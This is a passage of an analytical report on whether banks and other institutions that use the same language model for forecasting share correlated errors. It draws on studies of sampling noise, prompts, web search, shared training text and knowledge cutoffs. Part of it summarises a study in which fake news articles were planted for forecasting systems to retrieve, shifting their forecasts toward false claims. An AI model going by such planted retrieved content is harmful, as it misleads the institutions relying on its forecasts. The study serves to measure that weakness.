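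An institution might instead take one answer at temperature zero, perhaps because its auditors want to reproduce the forecast. If the supplier also removed the batch effects, every customer with the same prompt and documents would get the same number. That number may be as far from the model's average answer as a random one is, and every customer would share the deviation. In that case, the typical error in the example would stay near 0.20 while the correlation rose to 1.

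Averaging is already common in forecasting systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that makes ten runs per question as standard. On one set of questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, a difference of 0.0042. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the noise variance, so that variance must have been about 0.0042/0.9 = 0.0047, or 4% of the squared error of a single run. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. In another test, most of the gain came from the first five runs, so even a few repeats would remove much of the random variation. In the full system, another model also looks for disagreements among the ten runs and searches for evidence to settle them.

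Other systems gain different amounts from combining answers. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that the median of five answers generally forecasts better than one. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), averaging three answers from Claude Sonnet 4 improved the score to 0.143, from 0.146 for one answer at temperature zero. Averaging ten answers from a weaker Qwen model improved its score from 0.158 to 0.143. In a contest to predict how new ventures would fare, reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining several runs slightly improved three models' predictions and made a fourth's much worse. But even a small gain can make averaging worthwhile for an institution, since extra runs cost little compared with a bad loan.

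Averaging makes separate users' results converge even when single runs are very noisy. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash play thirty traders reading the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference, and measured how much their interest rate forecasts differed. The measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between press conferences. This is again c/(c + n/m), with c as the variance between conferences. One run had a reliability between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on which interest rate was forecast, while the mean of ten runs reached about 0.75. Collodel welcomes this, because other researchers who make enough runs will get nearly the same values. The study measured simulated disagreement rather than the probability of an event, but two banks that each averaged many forecasts from the same model would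 converge for the same reason.

### How large the noise is

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officers of American companies who had answered a quarterly survey between 2002 and 2025. For each of 6,075 survey responses, the model predicted the officer's stated optimism about the economy on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers made each request three times. About 96% of the variance in the model's scores came from differences between survey responses, and 4% came from differences between repeats. The standard deviation of the three scores for each response averaged 2.2 points.

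This shows that the answers were stable, but not that they shared an error, since a model that predicted every officer perfectly would also give the same answers each time. Detecting shared error requires comparing the noise with the distance from the right answer. The study's averages and regression results imply that the model's mean score typically differed from the officer's own by about 17 points, so noise accounted for very little of the gap. Some of the rest comes from the officers' moods and private knowledge, which no model could have predicted.

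The study's design also kept the repeated predictions close to each other. When an officer had answered before, the prompt included up to twelve of their earlier scores and the model's predictions for them. Graham and colleagues warn that rerunning the study later may give different numbers, because the supplier can change the model behind the name GPT-5.4 without notice. Such a change would alter all customers' forecasts at once, whereas sampling noise affects each customer's forecasts separately.

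Smaller models can be noisier when they forecast events. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a study of fake news articles planted for forecasting systems to find, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a small Qwen model twice on 500 settled questions without any fake articles. The two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and for 12% of the questions they fell on opposite sides of 0.5. Each forecast was the median of five samples, so single answers would probably have varied more. If the forecasts had been spread evenly from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.06 would have moved only 6% of them across 0.5, so an unusual number must have been close to 0.5.

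But noise explains little of this model's error. If the differences between runs followed a normal curve, each run had a noise variance of about 0.003. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, while market prices for the same questions scored 0.074. At least 0.17 of the model's squared error was therefore avoidable. Noise made up less than 2% of that, so a second run would have repeated nearly all of it.

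The same noise looks larger when each forecast is scored only as right or wrong. If two runs are each wrong on 40% of questions and disagree on 12%, their errors have a correlation of 0.75. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* scored answers this way, which may be why it found a correlation of only 0.68 between runs of the same model.

Forecasts from more capable models also vary similarly little between runs. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, ran a system based on GPT-5.4 five times on 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation of the five forecasts for each question averaged 0.041 and was below 0.10 for about 95% of the questions. This system relies less on chance than most. It starts with a statistical estimate of the probability, then multiplies the odds by a number for each further piece of evidence. When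 asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on a certain day, it calculated 24% from the current price and recent volatility, then lowered this to 19% with three adjustments. This procedure makes forecasts easier to check, but it also makes two users less likely to get different ones.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested another way of organising the work, in which the model keeps an updated summary of its evidence and current probability. On questions from prediction markets, this reduced the average standard deviation across five runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.094 to 0.030, but it slightly increased the noise in GPT-5.4. The prompts included the market's probability, which probably kept the answers close together. On one question from Metaculus, by contrast, five runs all started at 50%, searched for different things, found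 different evidence and ended with a standard deviation of 0.20. So even when the average is low, users of one system could disagree widely on a few questions.

Both suppliers have since released newer models. Unless those are much noisier than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sampling noise will rarely be enough to keep institutions from making the same error.

### Can the spread of answers warn of an error?

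Randomness could also help institutions see when to distrust a forecast. Weather centres build their ensembles for this purpose. The European Centre looks for the small changes to the starting conditions that will grow fastest, scales them to match the likely errors in the observations, and varies how the model calculates processes such as cloud formation. Forecasters then compare the spread with what happened over thousands of forecasts. In a good ensemble, the typical distance of the runs from their mean is about the same as the typical error of that mean. With fifty runs, the measured temperature should fall outside their range in about two cases in 51. If it does so much more often, the ensemble has too little spread, and the centre can increase the variation.

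Every user of a weather ensemble receives the same fifty runs, so the ensemble doesn't make users disagree. It helps them see what else might happen. A road crew that sees snow in fifteen of the fifty runs can load its lorries with salt even though most of the runs are dry.

The spread of a language model's repeated answers has no such built-in relation to error. In the example with a shared variance of 0.03 and a noise variance of 0.01, ten answers would have a spread of about 0.10, but their mean would typically be off by 0.18. Twenty answers could all be close to 30% when the best available forecast was 60%. An institution that took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would become more confident in a forecast whose error every other user shared.

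The spread of a model's answers could still be a useful warning if its average forecast is furthest off on the questions where its answers vary most. Dai and colleagues tested this on 1,614 questions settled after the models' training had ended. The variance between repeated answers predicted squared error better than the model's stated confidence did, but it was less useful for telling large errors from small ones among the questions with the most variance. Variance and error would also be partly related regardless of what the model knew. Forecasts near 50% have plenty of room to vary and a squared error close to 0.25 whatever happens, while forecasts near 2% can hardly vary and are usually close to the outcome.

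Murphy tried using the spread more directly, by pulling the average forecast towards 50% when the runs disagreed. When he tested different strengths of this adjustment on questions he had held back, making no adjustment worked best. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) reports a similar result in chemistry. Models predicted the properties of molecules three times each and stated how uncertain they were. Taking the spread into account changed the correlation between uncertainty and error by a median of 0.00 across 126 tests. It helped in every test on one set of molecules, but only by a median of 0.03.

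This weak relation isn't surprising, because temperature only controls how varied the text is, and nobody sets it from measurements of the model's errors. An institution could raise the temperature until the average spread matched the average error on past questions, but that would not make the answers vary most on the questions where the model is most wrong.

### When noise changes what institutions do

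Noise matters most when the shared forecast is close to the threshold at which institutions change their decision. Suppose that 100 lenders use the same model to estimate the chance that a struggling company will find new investors, and each withdraws its credit if the answer is below 0.50. Suppose also that single answers vary around a shared mean with a standard deviation of 0.05, about what Cao and colleagues measured. If a lender averages ten answers, the standard deviation of that average is 0.016.

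| Shared centre | Lenders that withdraw after one answer | Lenders that withdraw after averaging ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 58% | 74% |
| 0.45 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.40 | 98% | Nearly all |
| 0.30 | Nearly all | Nearly all |

With a centre of 0.45, sixteen of the 100 lenders would stay after asking once, which might be enough to keep the company in business. If the best available forecast was 0.60, those sixteen made the right decision by luck. At a centre of 0.30, the model's error is twice as large and practically no lender stays. Noise therefore helps least when the model's error is largest, unless the error leaves the forecast near the threshold. At least 5% of lenders go against the majority only when the centre is between about 0.42 and 0.58. If each lender averages ten answers, that range shrinks to between 0.47 and 0.53.

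Noise can also cause a withdrawal that the shared forecast doesn't justify. Suppose the centre is 0.55, so the lenders should stay, but each lender asks the model once every morning and withdraws for good the first time the answer is below 0.50. Each remaining lender has a 16% chance of withdrawing each day, and after ten days about 82 of the 100 will have gone. They would leave on different days, though, which would give the company some time to find other credit. If each lender averaged ten answers every morning, its chance of withdrawing within the ten days would be less than 1%.

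## Do different prompts and retrieved documents make users of the same model disagree?

An institution has more control over a model's inputs than over the randomness in its outputs. A bank and its competitors can each write their own instructions, add their own loan records and choose their own search service. If these choices made forecasts differ, and the differences remained after averaging, many institutions could use one model without repeating each other's mistakes.

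Banks that measured value at risk had a similar choice, because each could decide how much past data to use. Suppose that yearly volatility was 16% for several years and then 40% for the last 50 trading days. A bank that uses 250 days of data measures about 23%, and a bank that uses 1,000 days measures about 18%. If both were at their value-at-risk limits when volatility was 16%, the first must sell 30% of its shares and the second 11%. Both banks have to sell in the same weeks, although the choice of data changes how much each sells.

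Weather services adjust global forecasts to local conditions. If an office finds that the global model is usually two degrees too warm in a certain valley in winter, it can subtract two degrees, which removes an error that other users of the raw forecast still have. But if the model has missed a storm, this correction won't add the storm to the forecast.

A prompt or document that contains information the model lacks can remove part of the shared error, like the valley's thermometer. Rewording a prompt without adding information is more like choosing a different span of the same price data. Either change can lower the correlation between institutions' errors, so the correlation alone doesn't show which has happened. In the earlier example, the shared error has a variance of 0.03, the noise has a variance of 0.01, and the correlation is 0.75. If institutions reword their prompts and this adds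 another 0.01 of private variation, the correlation falls to 0.03/0.05 = 0.60, but each institution's typical error rises from 0.20 to 0.22. If each institution instead has private data that halves the variance of the shared error, the correlation also falls to 0.015/0.025 = 0.60, but the typical error falls to 0.16.

If the shared error is one standard deviation too high on some question, about 89 of 100 institutions will overestimate the probability, whether they use reworded prompts or private data. They will be too high by an average of 17 percentage points with reworded prompts and 12 with private data.

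### Seven models at the World Cup

*LLM-SoccerArena* had seven models from seven companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Large. Each gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes. The researchers used two prompts, one asking for the most likely score first and the other for the probabilities first, and ran each with and without web search. They asked for forecasts before each stage of the tournament, 24 hours before kickoff and two hours before kickoff. Every combination was tested, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The researchers recorded each forecast before the match, so the result could not have leaked into it.

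The Brier score in this experiment adds up the squared errors for the three possible results, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast of one-third for each scores 0.667. The models' average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and no difference between two models was statistically significant. The order of the prompt changed the average score by only 0.0008, well within the margin of error (95% confidence interval −0.0044 to 0.0029). Search had a larger effect, improving the average score 24 hours before kickoff from 0.535 to 0.512, a gain of 0.023 (0.004 to 0.040). Waiting until two hours before kickoff improved the forecasts with search by only another 0.002.

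Two prompts can be equally accurate on average and still give different forecasts for particular matches. Asking for probabilities first raised the share of predicted scores that were draws, such as 1–1, by four percentage points, but hardly changed the average probability of a draw. A user who acted on the predicted score would therefore sometimes have acted differently from one who acted on the probabilities.

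The correlation between the models' probabilities averaged 0.943 and varied little, with the least similar pair at 0.903. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical, averaged 0.0044. That is about the distance between a forecast of 50%, 27% and 23% and one of 59%, 22% and 19%. A difference of that size could matter to someone placing a bet, but it would seldom change which team a model favoured.

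Search did not drive the models' forecasts apart, even though each model could choose its own queries and read different pages. The divergence was 0.00452 without search and 0.00432 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The forecasts may be this similar because they are good. The bookmakers' final odds, converted to probabilities, scored 0.498. Using search two hours before kickoff, the models scored between 0.497 and 0.529, and their average forecast scored 0.507. If nobody could have beaten the odds, only about 0.009 of the average forecast's score was avoidable error and the rest was luck. On these matches, the models agreed closely but seem to have shared little avoidable error.

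Before the tournament, the researchers also asked each model which team would win each of the twelve groups. In Group K, all 28 combinations of model, prompt and search setting chose Portugal, but Colombia won. This was a correlated failure, but it doesn't show that the models had a common fault. If a favourite has a 60% chance of winning, 28 sensible forecasters would all pick it, and they would all be wrong two times in five. In the other eleven groups, 306 of the 308 choices were right.

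The experiment also provides little evidence about users of the same model, because it compared different models given similar inputs. Every forecast started from one of two standard prompts, and no model received a user's own files or instructions. Two banks that share a model give it different files and instructions.

### New wording and new instructions

Collodel tested rewording more thoroughly, in the simulation of traders who read European Central Bank press conferences. Of fifteen new versions of the prompt, ten made small changes, such as replacing "trading decision" with "investment choice", and five described the traders or the market in substantially different words. Collodel ran each version once on 30 press conferences and measured how much the simulated traders disagreed. The reliability of this measure (1 means no noise) was 0.66 for three-month interest rates, 0.60 for two-year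 rates and 0.55 for ten-year rates.

Changing the model had a larger effect than rewording the prompt. When Collodel compared versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, the three reliabilities were 0.50, 0.47 and 0.41. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, since the model test covered nearly all the conferences and the rewording test covered only 30.

Each new version ran only once, so sampling noise also lowered its reliability. A single run of the unchanged prompt had a reliability of 0.1 to 0.5 in the full set of conferences, no better than the reworded prompts. The 30 conferences may have been easier to tell apart than the full set, but these figures give no evidence that rewording added much noise. If two banks' prompts differed only in phrasing, most of their disagreement would probably disappear once each bank averaged enough answers.

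Instructions that changed the task had more effect. Collodel had a second model repeatedly rewrite the prompt to make the simulated disagreement match actual market volatility. The first rewrite told the traders to disagree more when the press conference was ambiguous, which raised the correlation between the two from 0.47 to 0.57 on conferences set aside for testing. Later rewrites added more elaborate rules, and the correlation dropped to between 0.35 and 0.48. A user with the first rewrite would have had noticeably better results than one with the second. But a good instruction is easy to copy, and once all users have it, their results improve without becoming more varied.

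*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* provides the best evidence that prompts can make users of the same model disagree. When ten copies of a small Llama model were given different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as the 0.40 between different models. Running the copies at different temperatures lowered the correlation about as much, to 0.45, but the group's accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference within the margin of error, so the roles seem to have done more than add noise.

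This may not fully apply to institutions. The questions were factual and built around popular misconceptions, and a small model may be easier to sway with a role than a large one. The researchers also made sure that the ten roles differed, whereas institutions write their prompts separately and often start from the same published advice. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) told every model to list reasons for and against an event and to think like a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. For their study of fake news, Lu and Zhang copied the design of an earlier forecasting system, which they consider typical of those in use. If many institutions do the same, they may ask their models for the same reasoning in almost entirely different words.

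*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found that most models' calibration was stable when the prompt changed. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance occur. Stable calibration is limited evidence that users with different prompts would get similar forecasts, because a prompt could raise some forecasts and lower others without affecting calibration. But it suggests that changing the prompt rarely makes a model's forecasts systematically more or less extreme.

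### When search leads to the same evidence

Search can remove some of the errors that users of a model share. It can also add a new one if it leads everyone to the same misleading report, and that error can reach users of other models too. This is more likely when users read more of the same documents.

Two runs of the same system can find different documents. *AIA Forecaster* describes one such system, built by the investment firm Bridgewater, in which the model chooses each query after reading the results of the last one. Averaging several runs removes most of the differences that come from chance, so lasting differences between users need a stable cause, such as a subscription that only one of them has or search services that rank articles differently.

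The choice of search service affects accuracy. Bridgewater's researchers compared two unnamed commercial services. When the model chose its own queries, the Brier score was 0.114 with one service and 0.118 with the other, compared with 0.123 without search. The gap between the services was about as large as the gain from averaging ten runs. Because the scores differed, the forecasts must have differed on at least some questions. But the researchers didn't report how correlated the two versions' errors were, and services that differ in quality can still lead users into the same mistakes.

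In Prophet Arena, the forecasting test that Yang and colleagues built, GPT-4o searches the web for each question, and all 23 models receive the same results. This is a sensible way to compare the models' reasoning, but an article that GPT-4o overlooks is missing from every forecast. Institutions that bought search results from the same company would be in the same position, even if each used a different model. None of these studies measured how many search services institutions choose among or how much the services' results overlap.

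Betting market prices are another possible common source. In the World Cup experiment, the researchers compared the forecasts' short explanations. With search switched on, explanations mentioned a team's recent form 68 percentage points more often, betting markets or odds 60 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. These averages cover all forecasts that allowed search, although the models searched in only 84.5% of them, and an explanation may not reveal what determined a forecast. But unlike an injury report, odds are already a forecast, based on the information that thousands of people have bet on, so two users who read different match reports but the same odds have been given much the same answer.

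In *AIA Forecaster*, market prices could partly replace search. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on public events, the model scored 0.116 with neither search nor prices. Prices alone improved the score to 0.103 and search alone improved it to 0.085, so prices brought about 40% of the improvement that search did. Repeating the market price would have scored 0.096, so without search, the model made its forecasts worse by adjusting the price. With both search and prices, it scored 0.075.

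Yang and colleagues compared the same four conditions on 100 events and found that models with only market data did nearly as well as models that also had news. When the models had the price, most of their forecasts were close to it, though they were usually more cautious than the market about events priced as almost certain. Adding news to the price also made the models more similar in accuracy.

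Search can bring forecasts closer to market prices even when the system isn't given those prices. Bridgewater's researchers tested their system on 1,750 questions that were still open, withheld the prices, and blocked the largest betting sites. With search, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the system's forecasts and the market prices fell from 30 percentage points to 23, most likely because the system found news that traders had already read. Search also brought the forecasts closer to the outcomes. On 64 questions that were settled soon afterwards, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better), while the market scored 0.111.

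Institutions that converge on the market price also share the market's mistakes. But the convergence was far from complete. On a harder set of prediction-market questions, the best mixture gave one-third of the weight to the system's forecast and two-thirds to the market price. It scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone, so the system must have added something the market lacked.

Search did not bring the World Cup models closer together, possibly because shared odds reduced their differences while different match reports increased them. Another possible explanation is that the models were already so similar without search that they could not get much closer. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the pages each model read and blocking some users from seeing the odds.

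### When more news makes forecasts worse

Karkar and Chopra tested what happens when several models read the same news. They asked four older models 150 questions from betting and forecasting sites, 25 in each of six subjects. The models answered first without news, then with the same news extracts, up to ten per question, found by the search service Exa. The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers that were right in three of the subjects.

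| Subject | News? | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Without | 44% | 48% | 40% | 56% |
| Finance | With | 56% | 52% | 68% | 60% |
| Entertainment | Without | 68% | 68% | 64% | 52% |
| Entertainment | With | 56% | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| Technology | Without | 68% | 64% | 72% | 68% |
| Technology | With | 52% | 48% | 64% | 68% |

In finance, the news helped all four models. In entertainment and technology, it made three of the four worse and had little effect on GPT-5. Each question counts for four percentage points, so a handful of misleading extracts could account for most of the change. The models also read the same articles, so their results are not four independent tests. But this shared reading also shows how a search service could cause correlated failure, since a few bad articles seem to have made models from three companies less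 accurate in the same subjects.

The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of geopolitical questions without news but had a Brier score of 0.40, worse than always answering 50%. The scoring probably sometimes treated the model's confidence in a "no" as the probability of a "yes".

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news changed a model's answer from right to wrong. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, one model first said no, because few trading days were left and the index was struggling to pass 6,000. After reading about record highs, it said yes. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model changed from no to yes after reading that such a rise was likely, although a tariff reported as possible may not take effect. The third question was about applications to an academic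 programme called MATS. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about that instead.

The last mistake would be easy for a person to spot, but every user who typed the question into that search service might get articles about lorries. Private instructions could prevent this by spelling out the name. Recent headlines and rumours are harder to guard against, because they are about the right subject and usually contain some information.

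Genuine news also worsened the forecasts of the small models that Lu and Zhang tested. With retrieval, a Qwen model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250 on 500 questions, and a Hermes model's from 0.192 to 0.226. The Qwen model became slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. Articles tend to cover things that might happen, and the model seems to have raised its forecast in response to almost any relevant article. Everyone who used this model with this kind of retrieval would have had forecasts that were too high.

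Lu and Zhang reduced the error score from 0.250 to 0.184 by telling the model to give more weight to past frequencies and less to speculation, and by keeping fewer, more relevant articles. They made both changes together, so it's unclear how much the new instructions contributed. Even the improved version did worse than a constant forecast of 15%, which would have scored 0.127. Bridgewater's results show that larger models with better search can benefit from news, so this bias may not be the same size for them.

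Lu and Zhang mainly tested how far false news could move forecasts, by adding invented articles to a large collection of real ones. They used repeated runs to measure sampling noise, and added balanced articles on the same topics to measure the effect of simply having more to read. The balanced articles raised forecasts by 3 to 7 percentage points. Misleading articles moved forecasts 13 to 23 points further toward the false claim than balanced ones did. Whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website made almost no difference.

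Models from two different families were misled, so an institution can't rely on switching models to protect it from bad coverage. Genuine reports can also mislead models. Lu and Zhang found that some of the worst forecasts in the runs without invented articles followed reports that happened to point to the wrong outcome.

Weather centres have a similar problem with faulty instruments but handle it better. They compare each new measurement with nearby ones and with the model's latest short forecast, and reject any that don't fit. News articles are harder to check against one another, because ten articles that repeat one agency's report can look like ten separate confirmations. Institutions that use different news services may still rely on the same original report.

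### What private data can and cannot correct

Private data can reduce shared errors in a way that rewording a prompt can't, because they contain evidence that neither the model nor an institution's competitors have. Suppose several lenders ask the same model whether a company will miss a loan payment, and the model is too optimistic about companies of that kind. One lender can see that the company has been drawing down its account, while another knows that a large customer has cancelled an order. Each has a reason to raise its estimate of the chance of a missed payment, and because the reasons are different, the errors that remain will be less alike.

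Collodel's study tests the effect of adding data separately from the effect of changing the prompt's wording. Without extra data, the simulated traders' disagreement was on average 0.028 percentage points higher than the market volatility it was meant to match. Adding the volatility before and after the three previous press conferences to the prompt changed this average error to −0.008, and the mean absolute error fell from 0.045 to 0.033. The ranking of the conferences by disagreement stayed much the same. The data therefore corrected a bias that every user of the original prompt would have shared. But these figures are public, so all users could make the same correction, and their remaining errors would then be no more varied than before.

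Private data also don't help with every kind of error. A lender's records may show that one company is in trouble, but they won't show that the model underestimates the chance of a recession, which is the error most likely to hurt many lenders at once. Lenders' records may also overlap, since several lenders may see the same late payment. And a model can misread a private document as easily as a public one, so institutions with different files might still make the same kind of mistake.

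Direct evidence on the effect of private data is missing. Bridgewater's system searched both an internal news collection and a commercial service, but its published score is for the two together. None of these studies measured the correlation between errors when several institutions used the same model with their own instructions, subscriptions and files. Such a test would need to vary the wording, public documents and private data separately, and average enough answers each time to remove the sampling noise. It would also need to report the size of the errors, because added noise also lowers the correlation.

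Part of this test would be quick. Researchers could measure how far users disagree on the day they make their forecasts, because the difference between two forecasts of the same question doesn't depend on the outcome. To measure the error that users share, researchers would have to wait until hundreds of questions had been settled. A bank could do some of the work alone by asking the model about new loans with and without its private files, then later checking which forecasts were better. The bank would learn whether its files help, but not whether its competitors' files correct the same mistakes and leave the same ones uncorrected.

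## What do shared web text and knowledge cutoffs change?

An institution can choose what text it gives a language model, but it can't change what the model learned in training, partly from public text that rival companies also use. Banks and weather services also depend on common data, but their data differ in kind and go out of date differently.

### Measurements, prices and text

Weather observations describe the atmosphere as it is now. Errors in them can mislead every forecasting centre at once, but they don't depend on what people believe about the weather and rarely last long.

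Value at risk relies on past market prices, which are accurate but may cover an unrepresentative period. If the last 250 trading days were calm, every bank that uses them will underestimate its losses in a crisis. The window moves forward daily, so a year into a crisis it contains only crisis days. A year after the crisis ends, it contains none, and the banks will again underestimate their losses in a crisis.

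Web text consists of what people chose to write, including opinions, predictions and copies of other people's articles. Even if every article is accurate, the collection can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 companies get into difficulty and 100 of them go bankrupt. If each bankruptcy attracts 50 articles and each recovery attracts two, about 74% of the articles describe bankruptcies, although only 10% of the companies failed. A model doesn't simply count articles, and it may also have learned the true rate from a table of statistics. But coverage like this would push the forecasts of every model that learned from it in the same direction. All three models in Spiro's study overestimated how often events would happen, though other causes could explain that.

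New text also joins the old instead of replacing it. An opinion from 2012 doesn't drop out of the collection after 250 days.

### How much text the models share

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) lists the training text of eight openly documented models, all of which used Common Crawl pages in some form. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J learned only from the Pile, a ready-made collection of 22 sources, including Common Crawl. The two Falcon models used RefinedWeb, which is made entirely of Common Crawl pages. LLaMA, OLMo and RedPajama all included C4, a filtered copy of pages from April 2019.

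C4 made up only a small part of those three models' training text, but it still had a detectable effect. When the researchers tested which monthly versions of Wikipedia pages each model matched best, the results for all three were skewed towards April 2019.

A decision at one shared source can affect many models. Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from its recent collections because of copyright concerns and stopped copying the newspaper's site, so every developer that had relied on it for those articles lost them at the same time.

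These models are small and old by current standards. Nobody outside the companies can extend the list to the models that institutions are most likely to buy. Many developers keep their training text secret for competitive reasons, and Spiro could only presume that the training text for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini partly differed. Outsiders don't know how much of it came from Common Crawl, how each company filtered it, or which archives publishers have licensed to more than one company.

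Even a full list of the websites used to train each model would understate how much their training text overlaps, because different sites repeat the same material. The version of Falcon trained only on RefinedWeb, which excludes Wikipedia's own site, still learned Wikipedia articles from copies on other sites.

### Human habits in models' forecasts

Investors commonly expect recent returns to continue. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model does the same. They used contests from Forcerank, a former website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the next week. For more than 1,200 contests, they gave GPT-4o the stocks' returns over the previous twelve weeks, without the companies' names, and asked it to make the same kind of ranking.

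People had given higher rankings to stocks that had recently risen, with the most weight on the latest week. GPT-4o did the same, with a similar pattern of weights across the twelve weeks. Its rankings were negatively related to what happened next, because stocks that had risen tended to fall back. It still extrapolated when the researchers replaced the numbers with price charts.

GPT-4o resembles people more in the rule it follows than in its individual rankings. Its ranks had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average human ranks, so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. People also reacted more strongly to recent losses, while GPT-4o reacted more strongly to recent gains. The tendency of stocks to fall back was weak, since only one of the last four weeks had a statistically significant effect.

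Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and a Claude model a year of monthly returns and asked where the American stock market would go over the next six months. Their answers had a correlation of 0.78, and the models extrapolated to a similar degree. The researchers take this as a sign that both models had learned the same human behaviour. The correlation doesn't measure shared error, because both models saw the same twelve numbers and any two forecasters who follow trends would agree.

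GPT-4o showed less of another human failing, overconfidence. Its ranges for a stock's next monthly return were meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time and did so 76.9% of the time, much closer than company executives came in an earlier survey. But its forecasts averaged a return of 2.2% a month, almost twice the 1.15% that the stocks went on to earn.

Newer models may extrapolate less. But the prompts in the ranking test contained no opinions about any company, so the tendency to extrapolate must have come from training. Asking the models to forecast from the numbers alone would not have removed it.

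### Text, architecture or training on preferences?

Besides shared text, Spiro suggests that similar architecture (the design of the network that processes the text) and similar training on human preferences could explain why rival companies' models make similar errors. In preference training, people compare a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to give more of the kind they like. The study could not separate these causes.

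Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points, slightly more than sharing a company did. But models there with the same architecture are often adapted versions of a single trained model, so they also share training text.

Preference training could make models answer in a similar manner. If people like helpful, measured answers, every company's model may learn to avoid extreme probabilities. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which a model's answers to the same task were less varied after preference training. But that result concerns variety within one model, and a model can lose variety without becoming more like its competitors.

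An outdated fact or a mistaken belief about one industry most likely comes from the training text, because the people who compare answers during preference training would seldom notice it. A tendency to hedge on every subject could easily come from preference training, and optimism about stocks could come from either source.

A proper test would be to train one architecture on different collections of text and compare the forecasts before and after preference training. Researchers have built a few families of models from text written before fixed dates, and these could be used for part of the test. But Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) note in *Fake Date Tests* that the ones they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern language models.

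### Where a model's knowledge ends

A stated knowledge cutoff can mean the date of the newest training text or the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. *FinCutBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives both dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2025 for the newest training text and February 2025 for reliable knowledge.

A model's knowledge is thinner for changes that happened shortly before its cutoff, because people go on writing about a change for years. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested how well models write programs for successive versions of software libraries. Where the software had changed, scores fell by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's cutoff and by another 8.3 points for versions released after it. Scores stayed level where the software had not changed.

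Old text can also outweigh new text in a model's training data. Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches best. They took monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured the probability that the model assigned to each. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best matched versions from 2019. New Common Crawl collections contain many old pages, and deduplication software misses copies with small differences, so old copies of a page can outnumber its latest version.

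In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used news instead. They asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable events since 2021 and looked for dates after which the answers became markedly worse.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Answers became worse after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, then January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, then December 2024 |
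| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, then May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Refusals lower the score in this test, so the score will understate the knowledge of a model that declines questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those about events from then until December 2024, and 95% of those about later events.

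The decline in February 2023 also appears in Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two models from the French company Mistral. The dates of the decline in these five models, from four companies, fall within a week of one another. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early declines like this may mark the end of one stage of training. Harder questions from that month onwards seem unlikely to explain the coincidence, because Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash don't show the decline. Perhaps a shared source contained less text from then on, but only the companies could confirm that.

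Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. Grok 4 gave November 2023, which was a year too early. The cutoffs that companies state can be accurate, though. For both Haiku 4.5 and the newer Haiku 5.5, the cutoff that *FinCutBench* estimated from financial questions fell in the same month as the stated one.

### When the rules change after the cutoff

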